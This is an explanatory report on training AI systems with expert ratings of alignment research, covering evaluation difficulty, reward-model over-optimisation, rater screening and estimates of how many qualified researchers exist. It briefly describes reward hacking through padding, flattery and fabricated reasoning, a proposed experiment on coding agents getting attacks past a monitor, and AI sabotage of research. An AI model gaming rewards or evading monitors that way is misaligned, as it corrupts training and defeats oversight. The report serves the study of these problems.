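# Expert raters of alignment research: how many there are, what they cost, and what their time is worth

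## Why would anyone train AI on expert ratings of alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers misuse of AI and other dangers. Much alignment research is experimental. For instance, researchers might train a language model to pursue a hidden objective and then test which auditing techniques find it. Other work is mostly reasoning and writing, such as working out how a future system could deceive its testers or setting out the case that a particular system is safe to release.

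Few people do alignment research, and they work at human speed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries about a period when AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems while safety still depends on human labour. Unless the problem turns out to be easy, the humans would then run out of time. This is why there is interest in having AI systems do alignment research too. One way to train them is to have human experts rate their research and use the ratings as reward, the number a model is trained to increase. Whether that is practical depends heavily on how many suitable experts exist and how much of their time it takes.

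### What a machine can score and what it can't

Benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule) can measure the results of some alignment research. For example, a developer who wants a model to stop flattering its users can run it on a benchmark before and after a change in training and compare the scores. AI agents already do this kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten alignment failures that benchmarks measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a problem that could be graded on a held-out test set, "unlike most of today's alignment research".

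*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, good output is hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree. Research on making models more capable tends to be crisp, because developers can usually measure the ability they want, change the training and measure again. Much alignment research is harder to grade, because researchers want to know whether a system will misbehave once people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by releasing a dangerous system and watching. They measure stand-ins instead, such as a weaker model's behaviour in a staged test, and someone has to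 judge how much those measurements reveal about the system in real use.

Choosing what to work on is fuzzy too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model from the AI company Anthropic write proposals for safety experiments, and recruited researchers to judge them. One proposal was to build a monitored environment for AI coding agents and measure whether an agent gets more attacks past the monitor when it can observe details like response times. Running the experiment would show the difference in attack success, but not whether the question deserved the time more than other questions did. A supervisor needs to know that before anyone runs the experiment.

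Experts have no answer key for such questions either, so using their opinions needs some justification. Leike claims in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that judging work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower claim that seems easier to defend, which is that an expert can grade an argument in its context without knowing the true conclusion. For example, nobody can say for certain whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but people on both sides can often agree that a given objection to it is relevant, or that the objection fails because the original argument had already dealt with it.

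Using a model instead of experts to judge research would be cheaper, but for now the model would be a noticeably worse judge. In August 2026, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with 50% for guessing. They put the figure for other human researchers at 77%. The sample is small, so each model's result could be off by roughly ten percentage points either way. They think later models could close the gap.

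### From a rating to a reward

A research artifact is a piece of research output that someone can judge, from a short proposal to a full paper with its code. A rating is one rater's recorded judgment of one artifact, as a score, a comparison or written feedback. A single form can collect all three. Baig and colleagues showed each researcher three proposals at a time and asked for scores from 1 to 5, a ranking, a confidence level and comments. An overall score of 1 meant the proposal was about as good as a typical language model's output, and a 5 meant it was comparable to a full-time safety researcher's work. A developer can extract preference labels from such a form, each recording that a rater judged one artifact better than another.

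The training loop then runs like this:

1. The model in training produces a batch of artifacts, say experiment plans.
2. Experts rate them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the experts' ratings.
4. The first model produces many more artifacts, the reward model scores each one in place of the experts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.
5. When experts stop seeing improvement, the developer halts, collects fresh ratings of what the model now produces, updates the reward model and goes back to step 4.

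Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran this loop on a scaled-down version of alignment research. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given research proposal. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. In the best versions of the loop, Opus ended up scoring Haiku's plans as highly as it did when it graded every plan directly. So the loop works at least when the expert is a model, which Ye and Benton call a simplification of real expert preferences.

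The reward model is meant to save expert time. Training directly on Opus's grades took on the order of 100,000 gradings, far more than a group of busy researchers could do.

The reward model is usually a language model that the developer trains further on the ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, describes how an open model learned to predict expert ratings of critiques, which are short texts attacking an argument. One test set included model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or less out of 1. Before training, the open model gave 29% of these a score of 0.9 or more, and after training it gave none of them a score that high. The improvement held when the critiques were reworded, so it can't come only from memorising phrasing. Nobody had yet trained a model to score well with this judge, and the post predicts that doing so will reveal many ways to exploit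 it.

That prediction concerns over-optimisation, which occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising during training while the quality of the output, as judged by experts, falls. The reward model learns from ratings of outputs produced early in training. Further training then pushes the AI towards anything that scores well, including outputs the reward model rates highly by mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning among the usual results.

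Ye and Benton give a rough formula for when a training step helps. Write R for the expert's score of an output, and A for how far the reward model scores that output above its average for the same prompt. One small step of training changes the expert's average score by about

η × E[R × A]

where η is the size of the step and E means the average over prompts and outputs. As long as the reward model favours the outputs that the expert also favours, the average is positive and the step helps. In their runs the agreement between the two decayed as training went on, and over-optimisation set in within a few hundred steps when they used an unimproved reward model. The formula is only an approximation: the expert's score sometimes fell even while agreement was still positive.

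Researchers have mostly studied this effect without humans. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set-up in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human raters and a smaller one learns from its preferences. Training against the smaller model first raises the gold score and then lowers it. More training data for the reward model helps, and so does repeating the loop, but only up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), also a simulation with a gold model, found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared completely, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

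The reward model's score keeps rising after over-optimisation begins, so only experts can reveal the problem. Developers therefore need experts throughout the training run, partly to check how it is going. When Ye and Benton put the expert's feedback into the reward model's instructions instead of retraining it, they spent most of their expert budget on watching for over-optimisation and choosing between candidate reward models.

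### Why evaluation may be the hard part

Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Among the obstacles other than deliberate sabotage by the AI, he concentrates on evaluation. Developers who can't tell good alignment research from bad can't use their judgments to train the system or improve it by trial and error. Judges will sometimes not know what to think of the research, and a system that learns from poor judgments may exploit their biases or cheat.

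Alignment researchers evaluate each other's work all the time, and anyone who thinks humans could solve the alignment problem unaided must also think humans can recognise a solution. But Carlsmith argues that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague, above all that he or she is honestly trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the judge has to find more of the flaws in the output itself. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Those proposals all came from one model answering the same question, though, so they may have differed little in quality.

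Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it, regardless of how deep the ideas are. In some fields, they check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was good or an explanation fits the data, but new experiments and mathematics keep correcting the answers, and the human record is strong. In conceptual research, people can only think about the work and argue. His standard cases are philosophy and forecasting the far future, where the record of agreement looks much weaker. He doesn't count Einstein's relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because it made predictions that observers could test.

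Under this scheme, much alignment research is normal science, including the finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code become misaligned in other ways. The early proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge were conceptual, because nobody could test them at the time. Much of the work of assembling a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe to use, is also conceptual.

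He does find reasons for comfort. Companies want AI systems to design products and do biology, which also lack simple scores, so they have a financial incentive to solve the evaluation problem. The difficulty of evaluation also slows the automation of capabilities research. Work on the problem has begun. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, from 2026, trained a model to write research plans, using grading rubrics that a program extracted from published papers. In a check that took 225 expert hours, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. Alignment may benefit less from this method, since it is a young field with fewer papers to draw on and, as Carlsmith points out, few experts to give feedback.

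This reassurance has other limits. A company can rerun a capabilities experiment that fails because of a bad evaluation, but a mistaken safety case could let a dangerous system loose. Methods from biology might also arrive too late. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental side of alignment first, then using the automated labour to find better ways of judging the conceptual side. This could shrink the share of research that needs expert ratings, but it wouldn't remove the need, because somebody has to test the new ways of judging against verdicts that people already trust.

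Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, and their objection would hold even if expert time were free. They argue that experts are systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the luminiferous aether. Training on expert approval then leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. More ratings can make a reward model match the experts more closely, including where they are wrong, and adding raters averages out careless mistakes but not a bias they all share. The paper's alternatives are to train on tasks that are easier to judge and rely on the skill carrying over, or to break a hard judgment into easier ones. Both still need capable human judges at some stage. The objection therefore counts strongly against treating expert approval as proof of safety, but much less against collecting ratings.

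### Two sums

Ye and Benton consider cases where an expert could judge any one output well enough, but the outputs come too fast or too few people are competent to judge them. The shortage can then be calculated in rater-hours, where one rater-hour is one hour of one rater's working time.

Demand in rater-hours = artifacts to rate × raters per artifact × hours per rating

Supply in rater-hours per year = qualified people × share of the working year each gives to rating × hours in a working year

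"Qualified" here means that a person's judgments of alignment research are good enough to train or test a model on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer wants ratings of 1,000 artifacts. Each artifact gets three raters because experts disagree, and each rating takes two hours, so the job needs 6,000 rater-hours. If 100 people are qualified and each gives 5% of a 2,000-hour work year, they supply 10,000 rater-hours a year, and the job uses 60% of that. If the artifacts are full papers that take each rater ten hours to judge, the job needs 30,000 rater-hours, which is three years' supply.

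Training can also be delayed even when experts have enough hours over the year. Fresh ratings are of the model's current output, so experts can't do them in advance. A round of 200 new artifacts on the original terms takes 1,200 rater-hours. If the hundred experts each spend 5% of a 40-hour week on rating, they supply 200 rater-hours a week, and the training run waits six weeks. To finish in one week, each expert would have to spend twelve hours rating.

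## Who is qualified to judge alignment research?

The supply estimate counts "qualified" people, but nobody can directly observe whether someone's judgment is good enough to train a model on, so a developer has to use a proxy. One is credentials, such as a PhD, publications or years in the field. Another is agreement, meaning that the person's verdicts usually match those of other experts. The most demanding is accuracy, meaning that the person's verdicts later prove right.

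Credentials are the easiest to check, and outsiders can use public information to count the people who have them. A list of publications shows that someone has done research and got it past reviewers, but it does not show that they can tell which of two other people's ideas is better.

Agreement among experts is closer to what training requires. If two experts' verdicts on the same proposal are unrelated, a reward model can learn very little from either. But experts who all make the same mistake also agree with each other, and an expert who is right before the rest of the field looks unreliable by this standard.

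The developer ultimately wants accuracy, but measuring it requires waiting until somebody has carried out the research and then deciding what counts as success. For a claim about how a future AI system will behave, the answer may come too late to help.

### How conferences and vendors screen people

Machine-learning conferences need thousands of reviewers, so their rules show roughly how low credential requirements can go in practice. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, asked its 2026 reviewers for research experience equivalent to a second-year graduate student's. They also had to be a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers in a related venue, though ICML let them interpret "primary author" themselves. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend which papers to accept, had to be at least as senior as an assistant professor, with substantial reviewing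 experience and knowledge of several sub-areas. The reviewer requirements could also change with demand. Submissions had to name a reviewer unless they were exempt, and ICML warned that its chairs might broaden the criteria.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sets no minimum credential in its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*. It asks reviewers to judge their own competence for each paper and to tell the area chair if they feel unqualified. Each review includes a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty).

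Conferences already use some junior reviewers. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) report in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* that NeurIPS found 36% of its 2016 reviewers by asking each paper's authors to volunteer one of themselves, and that 70% of these volunteers were PhD students. The volunteers' scores didn't differ significantly from those of the invited reviewers, except that they were slightly lower for clarity.

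Expert-labelling vendors, which recruit specialists and sell their judgments to AI developers, also require an interview or test. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, every candidate at one vendor, Mercor, has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent about their résumé and particular skills. Candidates can retake it up to three times. Some roles add a written exercise in which the candidate analyses AI responses using a rubric. A pass carries over to compatible roles, so a doctor who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning needn't repeat it for each project. An interview like this can probably establish that someone knows a field, but 20 minutes seems too short to establish whether they can judge a research agenda well.

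When tasks have right answers, a developer can give raters trial tasks and count their mistakes. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, with 16 students who were to check data extracted by a program from published papers. The students first worked through 50 warm-up examples, and the researchers looked at their error rates. The students then checked each other's work. A student who made a mistake lost $3 of a $5 fee, and whoever caught it gained $3. Over four rounds, the share of labels found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. This worked because anyone could settle a dispute by opening the original paper.

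Raters can calibrate without an answer key by judging the same items, comparing notes and revising their verdicts. Baig and colleagues chose ten raters by their experience in AI safety, which ranged from six months to four years, and had them discuss disagreements in pairs. These discussions, together with a filter for strong confidence, raised agreement with researchers outside the pair from 53% to 68%. The gain therefore isn't just partners persuading each other, but nobody knows whether the revised verdicts were more accurate.

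### Testing people without an answer key

A known-answer test for alignment research needs someone to supply the answers, and questions about future systems often have no result to look up.

An examiner can still use questions that any careful reader should answer the same way. For example, they could plant a statistical error in a paper, or include an objection that the original argument had already answered. Such tests would weed out careless or confused candidates, but they wouldn't show whether someone can tell an important research question from a trivial one.

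The examiner could also use senior researchers' opinions as the answer key, but then the test would measure agreement again. MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, tried something like this in 2026. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction and received a score for "research taste". MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with the mentors' choices. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. When an applicant ranked by a mentor was paired with one whom no mentor ranked, the test placed the ranked applicant higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

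MATS's general application score did about as well, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test may measure something that a résumé doesn't show. But the mentors seem to have seen the test scores, which would by itself create some of the link. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools also averaged 64 points, the same as the applicants with the top grade, so AI misuse is a concern for anyone who screens raters remotely.

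Real research outcomes would give an answer key that doesn't rest on opinion, but the length of the test is a problem. If candidates have to say which of two research ideas worked better, a test that passes 80% of those whose true accuracy is 60%, but only 5% of those who are guessing, needs roughly 150 pairs. Wen and colleagues' experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so the test would take each candidate about 23 hours. If good judges were right 75% of the time, about 25 pairs would be enough.

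Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested judgment against results that didn't exist beforehand. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert got an AI research problem and decided which experiments to run, and a coding agent ran them. The expert's final solution was scored on a hidden test set. Using a coding agent separates judgment from programming skill, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the solution. But this is an expensive way to screen people, since each of the eight tasks took about 30 hours to build and each expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including the expert's time.

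The method also depends on tasks that are easy to verify, typically with scoring that takes under ten minutes, and it doesn't cover the choice of which problems deserve attention. On these tasks the best AI model, Opus 5.5, already outperformed the best human attempts, using computing time an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently. So accuracy tests are easiest to build for the kind of research where developers need human raters least.

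### The novice-reviewer experiment

Stelmakh and colleagues used ICML 2020 to test whether people who don't meet the usual credential requirements can review well. They wrote to master's and junior PhD students in machine learning and related fields, mainly at five leading US universities, and 200 signed up. After 13 dropped out, they asked each of the remaining 187 to review one of 19 manuscripts that had no public reviews, as if for ICML, and 134 submitted reviews.

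The organisers removed the numerical scores and judged the reviews on their text. For 14 of the manuscripts, the authors also assessed the reviews they had received. Fifty-two of the reviews received excellent marks from everyone who read them, and all 52 reviewers accepted an invitation to join the conference. Only 12% of them met ICML's rule for volunteers that year, which required two papers at top venues and previous reviewing for at least one such venue.

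Each novice reviewed three papers at the conference, as a fourth reviewer alongside three regular reviewers. A senior researcher was available for questions, and the organisers sent examples, reminders and corrections of common mistakes. Meta-reviewers (ICML's name for area chairs then) rated the reviews without knowing which came from novices.

| | 52 novices | 3,012 regular reviewers |
|---|---|---|
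| Review quality, rated from 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Had submitted at least one review by the extended deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Took part in the discussion of a paper | 68% | 58% |
| Revised the review after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |
| Own expertise, self-rated from 1 to 4 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Own confidence, self-rated from 1 to 4 | 3.05 | 3.03 |

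The regular reviewers whom the chairs had invited for their experience or past performance averaged 2.11 for quality, still below the novices. Regular reviewers from the same five universities as the novices also averaged below them, so it is unlikely that the novices did well only because of where they studied.

The first-time reviewers had advantages. They had three papers each to review, against an average of 5.4, they had mentors, and they got papers they had asked for 99% of the time, compared with 88% for the others. First-time reviewers may also try harder. NeurIPS found in 2020 that its first-time reviewers seemed to write better reviews than its experienced ones. The meta-reviewers had no definition of quality to work from and may have been rewarding length. A thorough, helpful review can still reach the wrong verdict on the paper, and none of these measures would catch that.

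I find the screening stage more informative about credentials than the conference itself.

Of the 134 candidates, 72% had publications and 36% had reviewed before, compared with 77% and 37% of the 52 who got through. About a quarter of each group met the publication part of ICML's rule. The evaluators couldn't see these credentials, which barely predicted which candidates would write a good review. But nearly all the candidates were students or recent graduates of elite universities, so the result gives no reason to think that people without research training would do as well.

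The screening took one organiser two to four days and the programme chairs a few hours. Alignment researchers could copy the design by contributing unpublished drafts and grading candidates' reviews of them. This would require some people who can already recognise a good review, but not an answer key.

### Do expert ratings predict results?

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert ratings of 43 research ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and six of them concerned safety. Human experts had written 19 and an AI system 24. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned one idea, spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

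Before the work began, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.0 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ones. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. There were so few ideas that the final gap could be due to chance, but the drop in the AI ideas' scores relative to the human ones is statistically significant.

The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Early reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored the paper that would result. One was excited by an AI's plan to have native speakers judge the output, but the researcher who carried out the project used a language model instead. Changes like that affected only six ideas, and excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs that earlier reviewers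 had mostly overlooked.

Ratings before and after were nearly unrelated. The correlation between overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. These estimates are rough, since with 19 human ideas a true correlation of 0.5 could easily show up as 0.16. Noise in both sets of ratings also pulls the correlation towards zero. The study therefore can't show that early ratings are worthless. The inflated scores for AI ideas are a bigger worry for training, because a model rewarded for such ratings would learn to produce more of whatever made its ideas look better than they were.

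Wen and colleagues showed experts pairs of published ideas without their results and asked them to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts worked on natural language processing and had published an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, on topics that included alignment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%.

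That is no better than a coin toss, although the margin of error is about ±15 percentage points and the pairs came from a subset that Wen and colleagues call challenging. Counting only the best expert on each topic gives 60%, but they picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each guessed independently on nine pairs, the highest score would average about 69%.

Individual experts matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time, but this figure overstates their agreement because each expert's own vote is part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would each match their own majority 69% of the time. The reported figure implies that any two experts agreed on between 55% and 63% of the pairs.

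The outcomes were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right and 77% of a larger set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also reports 77% accuracy on its own test set, with a much smaller model. The descriptions evidently contain clues that experts miss or misread. Wen and colleagues found that people often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. The models also learned from thousands of examples with answers, and few researchers ever get such feedback on their predictions.

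Experience doesn't guarantee good forecasts in a neighbouring field either. *A/B tests* show two versions of a web page or product to different users to see which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the outcomes of 50 such tests and were right 48.5% of the time. A majority vote of their predictions was right on 24 of the 50. The paper attributes this to errors the practitioners shared, but voting also wouldn't help if they were all guessing independently.

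Experts can sometimes tell which of their own judgments are reliable. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts in physics, biology and chemistry predicted the results of recent experiments. The questions often required a number or a written answer, and the experts were right only about 20% of the time. But they also rated how predictable each result was, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. If alignment researchers can judge their own reliability this accurately, a developer could screen individual judgments as well as people, by asking for confidence ratings and discarding judgments made with low confidence.

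All of these studies concern forecasts. Rating finished work is easier, because the rater can check whether the experiment supports the conclusion without predicting anything. Someone who judges proposals poorly might therefore still judge experiment reports well.

### Three criteria for counting people

If "qualified" meant proven accuracy in judging alignment research, the count would be close to zero, since hardly anyone has taken a suitable test. The evidence on credentials is thin, but it's compatible with a minimum of research training and gives little support for demanding much seniority on top. Credentials are nevertheless what staff pages and author lists record, so a headcount has to use them. These three criteria do so, and each includes everyone who meets the one before:

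- Strict: the person has done alignment research for at least six months full time, or the equivalent part time, has been a primary author of at least two pieces of it, and directs other people's alignment research as a professor, team lead or fellowship mentor.
- Middle: the person has done alignment research for at least six months full time, or the equivalent part time, whether or not any of it was published.
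- Loose: the person meets either the middle criterion or ICML's 2026 rule for reviewers, which doesn't require any experience of alignment.

The strict criterion resembles ICML's bar for area chairs. The argument for it is that the people who meet it already decide which alignment research happens, so a developer who wants a model to share the field's current priorities would ask them. No study described here shows that they judge research more accurately than junior researchers do. The six months in the middle criterion comes from the least experienced of Baig and colleagues' raters, although their experience was in AI safety more broadly.

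People who qualify only under the loose criterion should do a trial review before their ratings count. In Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment, 52 of the 134 people who completed a trial review passed (39%). A first guess is that the same share of this group would pass, but that may be too high for alignment, because the candidates in the experiment had volunteered and were reviewing papers in their own field.

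## How many qualified people are there?

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so any count has to start from public sources, such as staff pages, lists of accepted papers or lists of fellowship mentors. It helps to compare these sources because each omits different people.

### Staff of safety organisations

The most direct method is to list the organisations and add up their staff. A public list from September 2025 has 68 active organisations in technical AI safety, with about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) between them. A companion list has roughly another 500 FTEs in policy, governance and advocacy, where most people don't do alignment research.

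The compiler used a search engine and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated how many staff each had from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The compiler describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses. One organisation appears twice, and another version of the list adds up to 604.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, objected that this count covers only people at AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research at places that don't call themselves safety organisations. The list also omitted most Chinese groups, including some with "safety" in their names, and gave the researcher's own centre 10 full-time equivalents when it had about 18. The compiler agreed that the list leaves out people who split their time, such as a language-model researcher who works on alignment methods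 for part of the year, and considered adding a category for them.

The correction to that centre's entry is weak evidence about the other 67, because people whose organisations were counted correctly had no reason to complain. If every entry were as far off, the true total would be about 1,100. The total of 620 FTEs also includes some overcounting. About 100 of them are at MATS, Constellation, Apart Research and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which largely train or host researchers, and many of their staff run programmes.

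Another reader pointed out that the compiler's figures for past years keep going up. The estimate for technical researchers in 2016 was under 50 in a 2022 version and is over 100 in the 2025 version. If the pattern continues, the reader argued, the current total is 50% to 100% too low. But the compiler also changed the method between the two versions, which weakens this evidence. In the old version, the compiler assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily. In the new one, the compiler assumes that it always had its present size, so the count includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company was founded.

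That shortcut also affects the growth rate. The compiler fitted growth of 21% a year, but assuming that organisations never change size means the total can rise only when somebody founds a new one, so the real rate has probably been higher. There seems to be no comparable list for 2026. At 21% a year, 620 FTEs in September 2025 would have become about 790 by December 2026.

### The large AI companies

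The list's biggest gaps are probably at the companies that build the leading models. It has 40 FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. The summary gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave around 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, compared with 70 on the list.

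These two counts probably measure different things. Olson's method isn't public, and as Mentat points out, a "safety" job could be in alignment research, in policy or in keeping abusive users off a product. As a count of alignment researchers at these companies, 373 is almost certainly too high, and the list's 85 is probably too low. In 2024, DeepMind's safety researchers put their own teams at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted, and said the teams had grown by more than a third in each of the past two years.

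AI companies could disclose how many safety researchers they employ, but most haven't. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), asked each company how many full-time-equivalent technical staff worked on its safety research teams. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no numbers.

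Reorganisations at AI companies are making qualified people even harder to count. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups under a new vice-president. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes one main team at Google DeepMind for technical work on existential risk. It also says that this team did most of the company's work on severe risks from frontier models two years earlier, but that a huge number of teams across Google are now involved. Someone who spends a third of the week on alignment in a product team might be a good rater, but wouldn't show up in any count of safety teams.

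### Authors of conference papers

Author lists can fill some of the gap that the academic critic described. A group of researchers built a tracker of every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers and classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. These include 999 of the 11,979 papers accepted in 2026, or 8.3%, up from 0.3% in 2019, though the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS.

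The group then searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and found them in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that it could retrieve. The search covered only the organisations on its list, and only first-page affiliations and the start of the acknowledgments, so it must have missed some. Even if it missed half, more than two-thirds of the papers came from people you would not find through a list of safety organisations. In 2019, five out of nine papers had such a link. The dedicated organisations publish more every year, but researchers elsewhere in machine learning have been adding safety papers faster.

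Many of these authors work on something other than alignment. About a third of the 2,328 papers are on adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or safeguards, much of which concerns misuse. The specialities closest to alignment make up about 60%, and they differ enormously in size:

| Speciality | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
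| Alignment training: training a model to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems whose work is hard for people to judge | 164 | 7% |
| Monitoring: watching a running system for misbehaviour | 53 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations: the theory of systems that pursue goals | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control: limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |
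| Model organisms: models with a deliberate flaw, built for study | 5 | 0.2% |

Conference counts understate the small specialities, so the table's low count for control doesn't mean that hardly anyone can judge a control experiment. Each paper gets only one label, so a paper on catching a misaligned coding agent might go under monitoring when it could equally have gone under control. The newest specialities have had few years in which to get papers through review. And much of the research never goes to a main conference, but appears as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts.

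Some alignment research isn't public in any form. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their oversight team's recent effort has gone into unpublished experiments on debate between AI systems. They also mention a control roadmap and a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute on the practical problems of control monitoring. The people doing this work may be among the best available judges of control or debate proposals, but a count of conference authors would miss many of them.

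Alignment training presents the opposite problem. A student who has written a paper on a slightly better algorithm for learning from preferences has done alignment research by any reasonable definition, but that doesn't mean the student can tell a good proposal about deceptive models from a bad one.

### An estimate for the middle criterion

The middle criterion requires six months of alignment research. No source counts people that way, so the estimate combines the counts above with guesses about what share of each group qualifies.

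The estimate for authors starts from the tracker's 1,743 safety papers from 2025 and 2026. If 60% are close to alignment and 84% come from outside the known organisations (the 2026 share), about 890 papers remain. Some people led more than one paper, which lowers the number of distinct researchers, but co-authors may also have put in six months, which would raise it. The table uses an assumed range of 0.7 to 2 qualified people per paper.

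| Group | Size | Assumed share who qualify | Qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on the list, extended to December 2026 | 790 | 60–80% | 470–630 |
| Staff in Olson's count but not on the list | 290 | 0–50% | 0–145 |
| Authors outside the known organisations | 890 papers | 0.7–2 per paper | 620–1,780 |
| Fellowship graduates of 2026 not in the other groups | 2,000–2,500 | 10–20% | 200–500 |
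| Total | | | about 1,300–3,100 |

Every figure in the third column is a guess. The guess for authors accounts for about two-thirds of the width of the final range. Someone could improve it with little effort by sampling a hundred of those papers at random and checking how long each author had worked on alignment. The table also counts one FTE as one person, which slightly undercounts researchers at organisations where some work part-time.

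### Fellowship graduates

The raw number for the last group in the table is so large that it needs explanation. One estimate from spring 2026 was that AI safety research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about three times the entire staff of the listed organisations.

Most of these graduates won't meet the middle criterion just by finishing. MATS runs for ten weeks, and SPAR, a remote programme that took about 300 people in one recent round, allows part-time participation. MATS fellows who do the six-month extension do qualify, and MATS said it had accepted 75% of one recent cohort for the extension. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year. With 120 fellows in each and the same rate of extension, MATS alone would add about 270 qualified people a year, though some of them would already be on a staff list or have a paper.

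Some people also go through more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found that 13 fellows had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and a training programme called ARENA. Those numbers are small, so double counting probably isn't the main problem with the total.

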